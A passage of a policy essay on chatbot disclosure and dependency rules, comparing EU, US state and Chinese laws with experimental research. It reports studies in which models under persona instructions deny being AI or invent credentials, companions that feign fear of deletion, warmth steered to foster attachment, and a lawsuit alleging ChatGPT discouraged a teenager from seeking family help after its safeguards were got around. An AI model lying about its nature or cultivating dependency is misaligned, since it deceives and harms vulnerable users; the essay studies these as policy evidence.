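| New York, section 1702 | In every companion interaction | Whether the notice appeared | Every three hours |
| Washington, HB 2225 | In every companion interaction | Whether the notice appeared | Every three hours; hourly for minors |

An automatic notice is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to open the app and look. But someone who talks to a companion chatbot for 50 minutes every night will see only the opening notice, because they never reach the third hour. Neither law defines how long a pause must be before a conversation counts as a new one, which matters for an app where the same chat continues for months.

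### What Europe counts as obvious

Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets it, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the article differently. In a covering note, the European Commission (2026) approved their content less than two weeks before the duty began and said they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the download page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered 23 language versions.

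A system falls under the article if it meets four criteria, which the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* also sets out in question-and-answer form:

- It is an AI system. Out-of-office emails and quick replies that follow fixed rules are not.
- Its provider intends it to interact, meaning that information or actions go in both directions. One question and one answer are enough, and the system may speak first. A spam filter does not interact.
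- The interaction is direct. If a member of staff uses AI to help write to a customer, the customer is dealing with the member of staff. A company cannot avoid the duty just because its staff could have stepped in.
- The system interacts with human beings, whether consumers or professionals, and not only with other software.

Limiting the disclosure rule to AI has an awkward result for older chatbots. A parcel company probably doesn't have to disclose a chatbot that sends only pre-written replies, but it must disclose one built on a language model, even if customers mistake both for a person named Emma.

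To rely on the exception, a provider must judge whether an average member of the system's likely audience, someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission accepts the exception only where "almost no doubt" remains. It does not think that people recognise a chatbot just because they know chatbots exist.

Its examples of obvious AI are mostly professional tools, such as coding assistants sold only to developers, diagnostic aids for trained health staff, and internal company assistants for employees trained to use them. It also lists home-appliance AI that helps only with the appliance, and characters in single-player games where plainly no other human can take part. Helpdesk chatbots, lifelike robotic pets and realistic virtual-reality avatars do not qualify.

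The fantasy innkeeper therefore needs no notice in Europe if the game is single-player, a more lenient result than under New York's S9051B. The kitchen speaker probably does need one, because it answers questions about much more than itself. So does the general-purpose assistant, although nearly everyone who downloads it knows what it is. The Commission reasons that a product open to the general public will reach children, elderly people and people with disabilities, who may be less likely to realise that it is AI, so its provider cannot rely on the exception.

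The Commission's reading nearly abolishes the exception for consumer products. It is also hard to reconcile with the article's test, which refers to a reasonably well-informed person and not to the most vulnerable one. A court might well apply the exception more broadly. The reading is still sensible policy, because a missing label can leave somebody confiding in, or paying, a person who doesn't exist, while an unnecessary label only adds a line of text.

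Article 50 does not specify the form of the notice, but under the guidelines a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is the word "assistant", a hidden watermark, or a general statement that "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier cases, including companion apps, products that children use, and financial or health advice. A provider that breaks the article can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

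### Silence and lies

An operator can fix a missing notice by putting a banner above the chat, without changing the model. But the banner doesn't stop the model from falsely claiming to be human. If a user asks about the banner and the chatbot replies that it is just there for the lawyers, the user is still deceived even though the operator has given notice.

Falsely claiming to be human is also worse than silence in most cases. Somebody who is unsure can ask, and a truthful answer settles the matter, but a lie takes away the easiest way to find out. So there is a stronger case for banning every conversational system from claiming to be human than for applying any labelling rule to all of them.

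Washington's rule is the clearest so far. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks, and from producing anything else that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. Because the standard is reasonable care, a single aberrant reply does not by itself break the law. The ban on conflicting output could also cover statements that only imply the chatbot is human, such as a character saying it has just come home from work and is making pasta. The rule covers only companion chatbots, so it does not stop a shop's delivery chatbot from claiming to be a human employee. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines would stop this, because they require a system to disclose what it is whenever somebody asks about its nature or seems likely to be confused about it.

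Disclosure is harder to require in fiction, because a user may want the system to play a human detective and stay in character. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable rule that separates a system's identity from its role. The system should always truthfully answer "Are you a human?", which is a question about identity, but it may say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?", which are questions about its role. It can therefore play the detective until the user sincerely asks whether it is human. Some users will ask as part of the story and get an answer that spoils the scene, but that is a small loss.

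The line that Gausen and colleagues draw allows a companion to say that it loves the user. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 9051-B* (2026) does not allow this with minors, because it bans output suggesting that the system is alive or has human emotions. It separately prohibits features that are deceptive about the system's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". A court deciding what is deceptive must consider even "credulous and unthinking" minors, a much more protective standard than SB 243's reasonable person. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation.

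Whether a chatbot has feelings should be treated separately from whether it is human. Section 1702 only requires a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, and something nonhuman, such as a dog, can still have feelings. A nine-year-old who has read the notice may therefore still believe that the character will be sad when the tablet goes off.

The wording on sentience is less satisfactory because the legislature wrote one answer to a disputed philosophical question into the definition. If a 17-year-old asks an assistant whether it has experiences, the answer "nobody knows for certain" might count as deceptive. A drafter could avoid this problem by prohibiting only unsupported claims to have feelings, which would be enough to protect the nine-year-old.

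### Do chatbots admit it when asked?

A rule against lying matters because chatbots do lie about being human, and did so before current language models. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021) collected more than 6,000 examples to help developers recognise questions such as "Are you a robot?", and found that systems at the time frequently failed to disclose that they were not human. One of them, Blender, explicitly claimed to be human.

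Newer models interpret the question correctly, so their failures have a different cause. Gausen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, put 20 direct questions about identity to six models in text, under 35 system prompts. With a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", nearly all the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When the prompt gave the model a name, a sex and an age, most disclosed less than half the time. When it also instructed the model not to say that it was AI, every model disclosed in less than 1.5 per cent of replies. Adding an instruction always to disclose when asked still left disclosure below 25 per cent.

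*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested whether three commercial models would disclose that they were AI when instructed to keep up a human persona. The researchers sent GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five messages that a suspicious partner might send, 20 times each, including "Are you a bot?" and a plea that deceiving people with AI is unethical. None of the models disclosed that it was an AI in any of the trials.

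*RealityTest* (2026), also from the AI Security Institute, is the newest and largest test. Its main improvement is that real people wrote the questions. The researchers asked 503 British adults about times when they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human. About 63 per cent said they had been, and about 90 per cent of the experiences they reported involved customer service. The researchers then gave 784 people in 49 countries a scene, such as a call from a bank or a chat on a dating site, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with a human. This produced 3,152 questions in five languages. The researchers put the direct ones to 17 text models and six speech models.

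| Study | No persona | Persona | Told to hide being AI or stay human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues, six text models | Nearly 100%, with one exception | Under 50% for most | Under 1.5% |
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, three models | – | – | 0% |
| *RealityTest*, best-performing models only | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |

*RealityTest* found disclosure rates from 8 to 92 per cent across its 17 text models when the system prompt described a role but did not mention disclosure. Models from the same company could differ greatly. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 13 per cent, while GPT-5.1 had a rate of 86 per cent. The wording of the question mattered even more than the choice of model. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones may behave better. But in every study, whether a model disclosed that it was not human depended on its instructions.

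Regulators can use this to decide what should count as "reasonable measures". An operator that writes "never say you are AI" into its system prompt has not taken any. An operator that writes only "You are Jane, 20, from Bristol" has not told the model to deny being an AI, but can expect it to do so quite often. That operator should have to include an instruction to answer honestly and check that it works with that persona, because a model's honesty as a plain assistant is little evidence that it will be honest in a persona.

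The studies also show that a rule requiring disclosure only on request would miss many people. In *RealityTest*, participants asked directly whether the stranger was human in only 31 per cent of their replies, although the researchers had told them to find out. Others asked whether the stranger was married or suggested a video call, and 37 per cent of the replies contained no explicit test of identity. Some of those participants had misunderstood the task, but many played along with the scene, looked for confirmation in the context or broke off the conversation. People asked directly less often in the dating scenes, probably because they didn't want to offend a real match, and such politeness helps swindlers. Gausen and colleagues concede that disclosure on request cannot help people who never think to ask, such as parents who hear a cloned voice of their child asking for ransom money. A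 notice at the start of the conversation would cover people who don't ask, but only honest operators can be expected to provide one.

### Invented credentials

A system can also lie about its qualifications. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested sixteen openly available models on questions about their expertise, beginning with "How did you acquire your knowledge?" With no persona, or as an ordinary AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8 per cent of replies. When Diep told them they were professionals with human careers, they acknowledged it in an average of 36.2 per cent.

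| Persona | Replies that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Some models playing the neurosurgeon described their medical school and their years as a resident. The prompt had given them 25 years of experience at top medical centres, so they were elaborating on a false background it had supplied. The professions are not strictly comparable, because some prompts supplied more of a human past than others. A reply could also leave out any mention of AI without inventing a degree.

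In Diep's second experiment, a specific instruction to be honest worked much better than a general one. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" to the instructions for a model playing a neurosurgeon raised disclosure only from 22.7 to 26.2 per cent. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6 per cent while the model kept its role, though a third of the replies still did not disclose.

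False credentials need their own rule because a notice that the system is AI does not contradict them. A user who knows that a wellness character is software may still believe its claim that it is a licensed therapist, or that doctors have approved its advice, and may stop seeing a real therapist as a result. Diep counted a reply as disclosing even if it continued in the professional's voice, so a model could pass the test and still leave this false impression in place.

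S9051B prohibits output implying that a chatbot has a professional relationship with a minor. This covers a chatbot posing as a therapist but, on a literal reading, also one that calls itself a pupil's tutor. In the EU, the Commission points out that consumer law already prohibits misleading statements about a product's main characteristics, whether or not it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. A general rule of this kind fits the problem better because, whatever the user's age, it would prohibit a chatbot from falsely claiming to be a qualified doctor but still let it truthfully say that it can help someone practise French.

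### When an agent contacts somebody else

All these rules assume that the person talking to the system has chosen to use it. But an AI agent that books a table, haggles over a used car or writes to a landlord on its user's behalf also talks to people who did not choose to use it.

Most American companion chatbot laws do not protect these people. Washington defines a user as somebody who interacts with a companion chatbot "for personal use", which does not cover a restaurant receptionist at work. California's SB 1001 protects anyone in the state with whom a bot communicates, but only online and only against deception meant to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

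The Commission's guidelines go much further. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If its provider cannot know in advance whom it will contact, the provider must design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a human. The guidelines suggest, for instance, an AI label at the top of an agent's emails. A message that the user has properly reviewed and personally sent needs no label, because the user is then the writer. The duty rests on the provider, which makes sense because few users could check whether their agent identifies itself.

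A receptionist has a strong claim to know that a caller is software, because whether the caller is human affects how patient she needs to be, whether a joke is worth making, and whether someone is suffering through a forty-minute hold. A car dealer may reasonably want to know that the other side can haggle without getting tired.

At the start of a conversation, people have a weaker claim to know who sent the agent. The Commission wants somebody to be accountable for what the agent does, and a dealer who agrees a price needs a name. But a woman may not want to give her name just to ask a clinic about its opening hours, and a flat-hunter with a foreign surname may have good reasons to ask whether a flat is still available before giving his. People often make such enquiries anonymously. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, so the duty to name the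 user comes from the Commission's interpretation. It would be better to require the name once the agent makes a commitment or asks the other person to spend money or effort.

### Reminders for people who already know

Most users of companion apps already know they are talking to a chatbot. In the opinion article *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeated reminders may do these users more harm than good. Many confide in a chatbot because it is not a human who might judge them or gossip, so a reminder may not discourage them from confiding. Reminders every few hours may also deepen the loneliness and distress of someone who is isolated and feels that the chatbot is their only support.

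This is plausible, and it is a serious objection to a duty meant to protect vulnerable users. But the article's argument rests on related research, not on a trial comparing lonely people who received reminders with those who did not.

The main reply is that users who know a chatbot is not human when they open the app may not keep this in mind through months of affectionate conversation. Washington's legislature gave this as a reason for its law, finding that companion chatbots may blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction, especially for minors. *RealityTest* describes companion users whose awareness may fade over time, but it has little evidence of this, since only seven of the 356 reports of uncertainty its researchers collected involved AI companions or therapy. The Commission also expects companion apps to give reminders, but warns that people stop noticing a banner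 they see too often.

The two sides are partly talking about different users. A reminder could help somebody who has begun to believe that the character is a real woman in another city, but it could hurt somebody who has no such illusion and is having a bad night. Scheduled reminders reach both. The Commission's other condition is better targeted because it requires disclosure when the conversation suggests that the person is confused. Together with a notice at the start and honest answers on request, this would reach most people who need to be told. Scheduled reminders are easier to defend for children, who may find it harder to remember that the chatbot is not a person. The wording also matters. "You are talking to an AI. Is there somebody you could call tonight?" tells an isolated person the same fact as "This is not a human" and is less likely to feel like a rejection.

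### What a notice changes

People sometimes act differently when they know they are talking to software. In a field experiment that Luo and colleagues published in 2019, more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers became curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less caring.

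Some of that loss was probably prejudice, because the bot did the job as well as the proficient staff. But customers are entitled to their prejudices about whom to buy from. The loss also explains why operators can't be relied on to disclose voluntarily. Luo and colleagues also found that disclosing later in the call did less damage to sales. If a law doesn't specify when the notice is due, companies therefore have an incentive to wait until the customer is nearly persuaded. This is a good reason for the EU's rule that the notice must come no later than the first interaction. The calls took place when few people had spoken to a capable chatbot, and customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly, so the effect may well be smaller now.

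Labels seem to have much less effect on whether an argument persuades. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. They measured support for the policy on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after participants read the message.

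On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under two points. Compared with the human label, it lowered persuasion by about one point, which could easily be chance. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so the small effect wasn't because people overlooked or doubted the label. Among older participants, messages labelled as AI were about three points less persuasive than those labelled as human.

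Other studies have found that AI labels count against a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which participants judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, and another in which participants preferred vaccine messages without an AI label. But people can prefer a message without being persuaded by it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured persuasion. Their messages were also sober and full of evidence, and such messages may persuade people whoever the author is. We cannot tell from a single paragraph about college sport how a label would affect users when a character they have known for a year recommends a product or a candidate.

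The evidence suggests that disclosure helps most when people have a decision to make that depends on whom they are dealing with. It lets them hang up, ask for a member of staff, withhold their bank details or stop writing to a lover who doesn't exist. For those decisions, a notice at the start and an honest answer to a direct question are worth requiring of every conversational system, even a simple parcel bot. Both are so easy to provide that a precise test of who would have been misled is hardly worth arguing over. But criminals will ignore the duty, and a user who reads the notice and carries on may be just as easily persuaded as before. Somebody who cancels dinner with friends to talk to a character they know is software has already benefited from disclosure, so any further duty to that person needs a different justification.

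## Dependency: which forms of attachment should bring duties

Someone who cancels dinner with friends to talk to a companion character may simply have preferred the character that evening. People also cancel dinner to finish a novel, and this gives the novelist no duty to them. A legislator who wants to impose duties for dependency therefore has to explain what makes some attachments to software worse than being absorbed in a novel, and how a regulator would recognise them.

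### Use, attachment and dependency

Frequent use alone is weak evidence of dependency, though operators can easily measure it from their session logs. A programmer may keep an assistant open for eight hours a day and close it without difficulty, while a man who talks to a companion app for twenty minutes a night may have stopped calling his sister.

Attachment is an emotional bond, an idea the psychologist John Bowlby developed to describe infants and their caregivers and later researchers extended to romantic partners and pets. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) describes its components as seeking to be near someone, turning to them for comfort (a "safe haven") and relying on them as a "secure base". The usual questionnaires for adults measure how anxious people are about relationships and how much they avoid closeness, but not their bond with anyone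 in particular. Newer ones cover feelings about the chatbot itself. The questionnaire in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) covers fear of losing the connection, guilt about neglecting the AI and a wish to comfort it.

A strong attachment can be harmless. Dependency is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces other support or harms them. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used one scale for emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. It used another for compulsive use with bad consequences. Other scales adapt the criteria for addiction, such as withdrawal and loss of control. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) warns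 that a person who uses a chatbot heavily to work faster can get the same "problematic use" score as one who uses it to cope with loneliness.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults on average disagreed with the statements on dependency scales, including one about feeling anxious or upset without access to a chatbot. Few of them may have been dependent, or the statements may describe something more dramatic than what dependent people feel.

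Displacement is even harder to measure. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That person would score high for dependence on most scales, but the chatbot may not have displaced anybody, and taking it away could make things worse. A regulator would need to know whether users have tried to cut down and failed, and whether they see other people less than they used to, neither of which is measured by a questionnaire about feelings towards a chatbot.

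### Heavy users and lonely users

In the best-known trial, Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported some small advantages for voice that faded among heavier users. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. It still reports that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, but this is a correlation.

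That correlation does not show that the chatbot harmed them. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let people decide how long to talk. Somebody whose partner moves out in the second week may well talk to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier, and adjusting for how lonely they were at the start doesn't correct for that. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants used it for about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user for under 28 minutes, so the trial can't rule out harm at three hours a day either.

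Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, combined this trial with an automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. They found a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. An average over all users could therefore look reassuring while a few were in serious trouble. This analysis can't show whether ChatGPT caused the trouble or whether users already had it when they turned to ChatGPT.

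Following people for longer strengthens the evidence only a little. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged had lower well-being, even allowing for their well-being at the start, and spending less time with people in person statistically accounted for most of the link. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all at once, and people who had lost touch with their friends for some other reason would produce the same pattern. Nearly two-thirds of the original users also dropped out, and they may have differed from those who stayed.

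The clearest evidence that chatbot use itself has an effect comes from an experiment that took chatbots away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 web addresses. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person, but their emotional state didn't change. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they were free to use AI assistants again.

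The effect is small, and the trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in. About 26 per cent of the one-day group did not finish, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, probably because the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group less than $6. The trial also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, which presumably removed the most dependent people.

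About 84 per cent of the participants in Zhao and colleagues' study used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said that when they didn't have ChatGPT, they asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked it. This shows that a useful assistant can displace some human contact without anyone becoming attached to it. That matters for society, but it's a weak basis for a legal duty, because products such as cookbooks also reduce the need to ask other people for help.

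### When the system seeks a relationship

Evidence about how a chatbot behaves is more useful to a regulator, because the operator controls that behaviour. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the behaviour directly. They found a pattern in the internal activity of an openly available model, Llama 3.1, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, confiding in them and showing an interest in them. They set the model's warmth at five levels by adding the pattern to make it warmer or subtracting it to make it colder.

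They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions for a month of short weekday conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI (0–100) | +10.3 points |
| Relying on the AI (0–100) | +2.7 points |
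| Wanting AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | No detectable difference |
| Social health, including loneliness | No detectable difference |

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the warmth caused these differences. Lonely people seeking out warm chatbots cannot explain them.

In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew. The researchers were particularly interested in people who come to want something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from gambling and drugs. Over the month, 23 per cent of participants showed this pattern with the AI. The researchers estimate that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one produced one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every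 11 among those who also discussed emotional subjects.

The researchers call this pattern "dependency", which goes further than their evidence. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and the sadness rose mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. People can be sad to lose a pleasant daily habit and still manage well without it, and the trial didn't test whether participants could stop. It shows that a company can produce attachment, and a demand for more of it, by making a chatbot warmer. It doesn't show that the attachment harmed anyone, but participants felt no better after a month, so it gives little reason to recommend the chatbot.

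The effects peaked at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to that peak. A ban on extreme warmth would therefore miss the versions people get most attached to.

### The case for companions

Other trials are less alarming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one that assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is a reason not to count every daily habit as a dependency.

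Some people benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of the well-being app Flourish among students at several institutions, found improvements in some positive moods, mainly the calmer ones. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, 3 per cent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and relied on users' own beliefs about what had helped, but a regulator who takes reports of harm seriously on similar evidence should take these reports seriously too.

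Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their relationships with AI partners had done them good. Some used the AI between therapy sessions. One said it had helped so much with his stress that he had stopped both medication and therapy. He counted this as a success, and it may have been, but the AI may also have replaced support he still needed. An interview isn't enough to tell which.

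### Which features are to blame

Legislators tend to regulate particular features, but the evidence that those features cause harm is uneven. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces possible routes from design choices to harm, but presents them as hypotheses for others to test.

Expressed affection is the feature with the best evidence, which comes from Kirk and colleagues. It is also the hardest to restrict, because showing affection is a large part of what a companion chatbot is for.

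There is surprisingly little evidence that a chatbot's memory increases attachment. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. People noticed the difference, but memory mostly had no effect on their attachment or their health. It did move them about 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool, compared with 14 points for warmth. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for five days. Some had a chatbot that remembered them, some had one that was given their answers to a questionnaire, and the rest had one with neither feature. Whichever version they had, people came to feel closer to the AI mainly because they kept talking to it. But five days or even a month is short, and memory may matter more after a year of conversations.

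Constant availability is a plausible cause of dependency, but these trials did not isolate its effect. A friend gets tired or moves to another city, whereas Knox and colleagues point out that a companion relationship has no natural end. The trials also left notifications largely untested, because the researchers decided when people should talk. An operator could test the effect of notifications fairly cheaply by switching off unprompted messages for a random half of its users and seeing who still comes back, and a regulator could reasonably ask for the result.

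Simulated need is the oddest feature on the list. A character that seems to need looking after gives people a reason to stay even when they would be better off leaving. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew the character was a program but worried about what would happen to her if the user could no longer log in. Other users felt guilty about deleting their accounts, and some companion chatbots have reportedly described themselves as hurt or afraid at the prospect of deletion.

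No trial here has tested simulated need by itself, but the argument for restricting it is stronger than the argument for restricting memory, because memory makes a chatbot more useful, while pretending to suffer when the user goes to bed mostly benefits the operator. An app that keeps simulating need could at least let the character's story end happily. Knox and colleagues mention Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, some of which upset their young owners by dying of neglect, while others grew up, found a partner and left.

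### Replika, Garcia and Raine

Three cases have shaped the debate about companions, and they support rather different conclusions.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and the lack of any real age check. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. Both actions enforced data protection law, so the authority did not have to prove that Replika had made anybody dependent.

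Around the time of the order, Luka removed erotic role-play from the app worldwide. Many users complained that their partners had turned cold overnight, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. The following month Luka restored the feature for people who had signed up before February. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion communities on Reddit, cites a news report of the reversal.

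The removal and the distress that many users expressed are both well documented, though people who post on a forum are probably more attached than most. The case shows that withdrawing a companion can hurt people even if using it did them no harm. A regulator's order that protects future users may therefore hurt current ones. A duty to give notice before shutting down or drastically changing a companion would help, as would a right to keep one's conversations. China's new rules let users copy their chat histories, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*.

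*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. *China Is Worried About AI Companions* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) summarises the allegation that he became deeply invested in one character and that it subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. His death and his use of the app are established, but the parties have since settled, so no trial will decide whether the app caused his death.

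*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general-purpose assistant. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in California in April 2025. According to his parents' complaint, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he got around its safeguards and that he had been at risk long before he used it. Neither side disputes that he had long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. They disagree about what caused his death and whether a better design would have saved him.

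A single case can prove that a failure is possible. If the logs show that a chatbot told a suicidal teenager to keep quiet, its safeguards failed and should be fixed, even without a statistical study.

But individual cases can't show how often this happens, or whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in 2025. At the worldwide annual rate of roughly nine suicides per 100,000 people, about 60,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many would have written to it beforehand. ChatGPT might make some suicides more likely and prevent others, but the prevented ones don't lead to lawsuits, so court cases can't show the overall effect.

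### Four ways to trigger a duty

Legislators have tried several ways of turning these worries into rules.

| Trigger | Law | What brings the duty into force | What the operator must know about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | China | More than two hours of continuous use | Length of the session |
| Signs of reliance | China | The user seems excessively reliant | Habits and emotions over time |
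| Simulated dependence | Colorado, from 2027 | A reply that simulates emotional dependence | Whether the user is a minor |
| Old personal information | New York's S9051B, from 2027 | Using it after twelve hours or in a later session | Whether the user is a minor |

Time is the simplest trigger for a duty. China requires a reminder after two hours, and California requires one for children after three. Operators can comply by measuring time, without reading conversations. But two hours has little to do with dependency. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged less than half an hour a day, and Kirk and colleagues produced measurable attachment with conversations of five to ten minutes. The reminder would reach none of these people, though it would interrupt a student who spends over two hours on an essay. It's a harmless prompt to take a break, but it doesn't protect against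 dependency.

China's other trigger is excessive reliance, which is the real problem. CADE reports that providers must intervene when they detect signs of it, and must not design their services to encourage addictive use. The draft was more explicit about detection. According to Singer and Sheehan, it required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, as long as they protected users' privacy.

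Colorado instead regulates the chatbot's replies. Tobey and colleagues report that companies must take "reasonable measures" to keep replies to minors from simulating emotional dependence or being cut off from support offline. The wording is strange because a reply can most obviously simulate the chatbot's own dependence on the user. It covers "I can't cope when you're gone", but it may not cover a reply that makes the child dependent without pretending to need anything, such as "You can always come to me first", unless a court finds that the reply simulates isolation from other people.

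The narrow reading is still a sensible rule. It prohibits replies that give children a false reason to stay, and an investigator can check compliance by reading transcripts. In August 2026 Colorado's attorney general proposed rules on what counts as reasonable. The factors include whether effective safeguards were available and how well the company tested, monitored and corrected its product. A company that tested its characters and fixed the problems it found would be in a much better position than one that never tested them, even if both companies' characters gave the same bad reply.

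New York's twelve-hour limit on what a chatbot may recall about a child has the weakest support. In the trials, warmth and repetition mattered far more than memory, and a chatbot can be just as affectionate without remembering anything. This undercuts what was presumably the legislature's reasoning, that a chatbot can't sustain a relationship with someone whose troubles it has forgotten. Twelve hours also seems arbitrary. If a child mentions a quarrel at breakfast and again at bedtime, just over twelve hours later, the chatbot would be barred from recalling the first mention, even in one unbroken session.

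The other prohibitions in the New York State Senate's law deal with dependency more directly. The law bans emotional appeals to minors and bans encouraging them to isolate themselves, keep their chats secret or avoid seeking help from suitable adults. These prohibitions would be worth having even if the memory rule were removed.

### Watching the system or watching the user

Colorado's duty depends on what the system does, while China's duty to intervene depends on the state of the user. A duty like Colorado's applies before anyone is hurt, and a regulator can use invented users to test compliance. But it can't help people who grow dependent on a chatbot that has done nothing wrong. For example, someone with no other company may come to rely on a polite, unemotional assistant because it always answers.

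*The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) gives a further reason to look at users. It argues that some vulnerabilities emerge through the relationship with the chatbot, so the law can't list the vulnerable groups in advance. An adult who was well when he downloaded the app may be struggling six months later, and rules that protect only minors would not cover him.

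An operator can't respond to a user's state without knowing what it is. To find out, it would have to analyse every user's intimate conversations over months for signs of loneliness and attachment. People who knew this might stop confiding, including those whom confiding helps. The analysis would also give the operator a list of its most attached customers, which would be very valuable for marketing.

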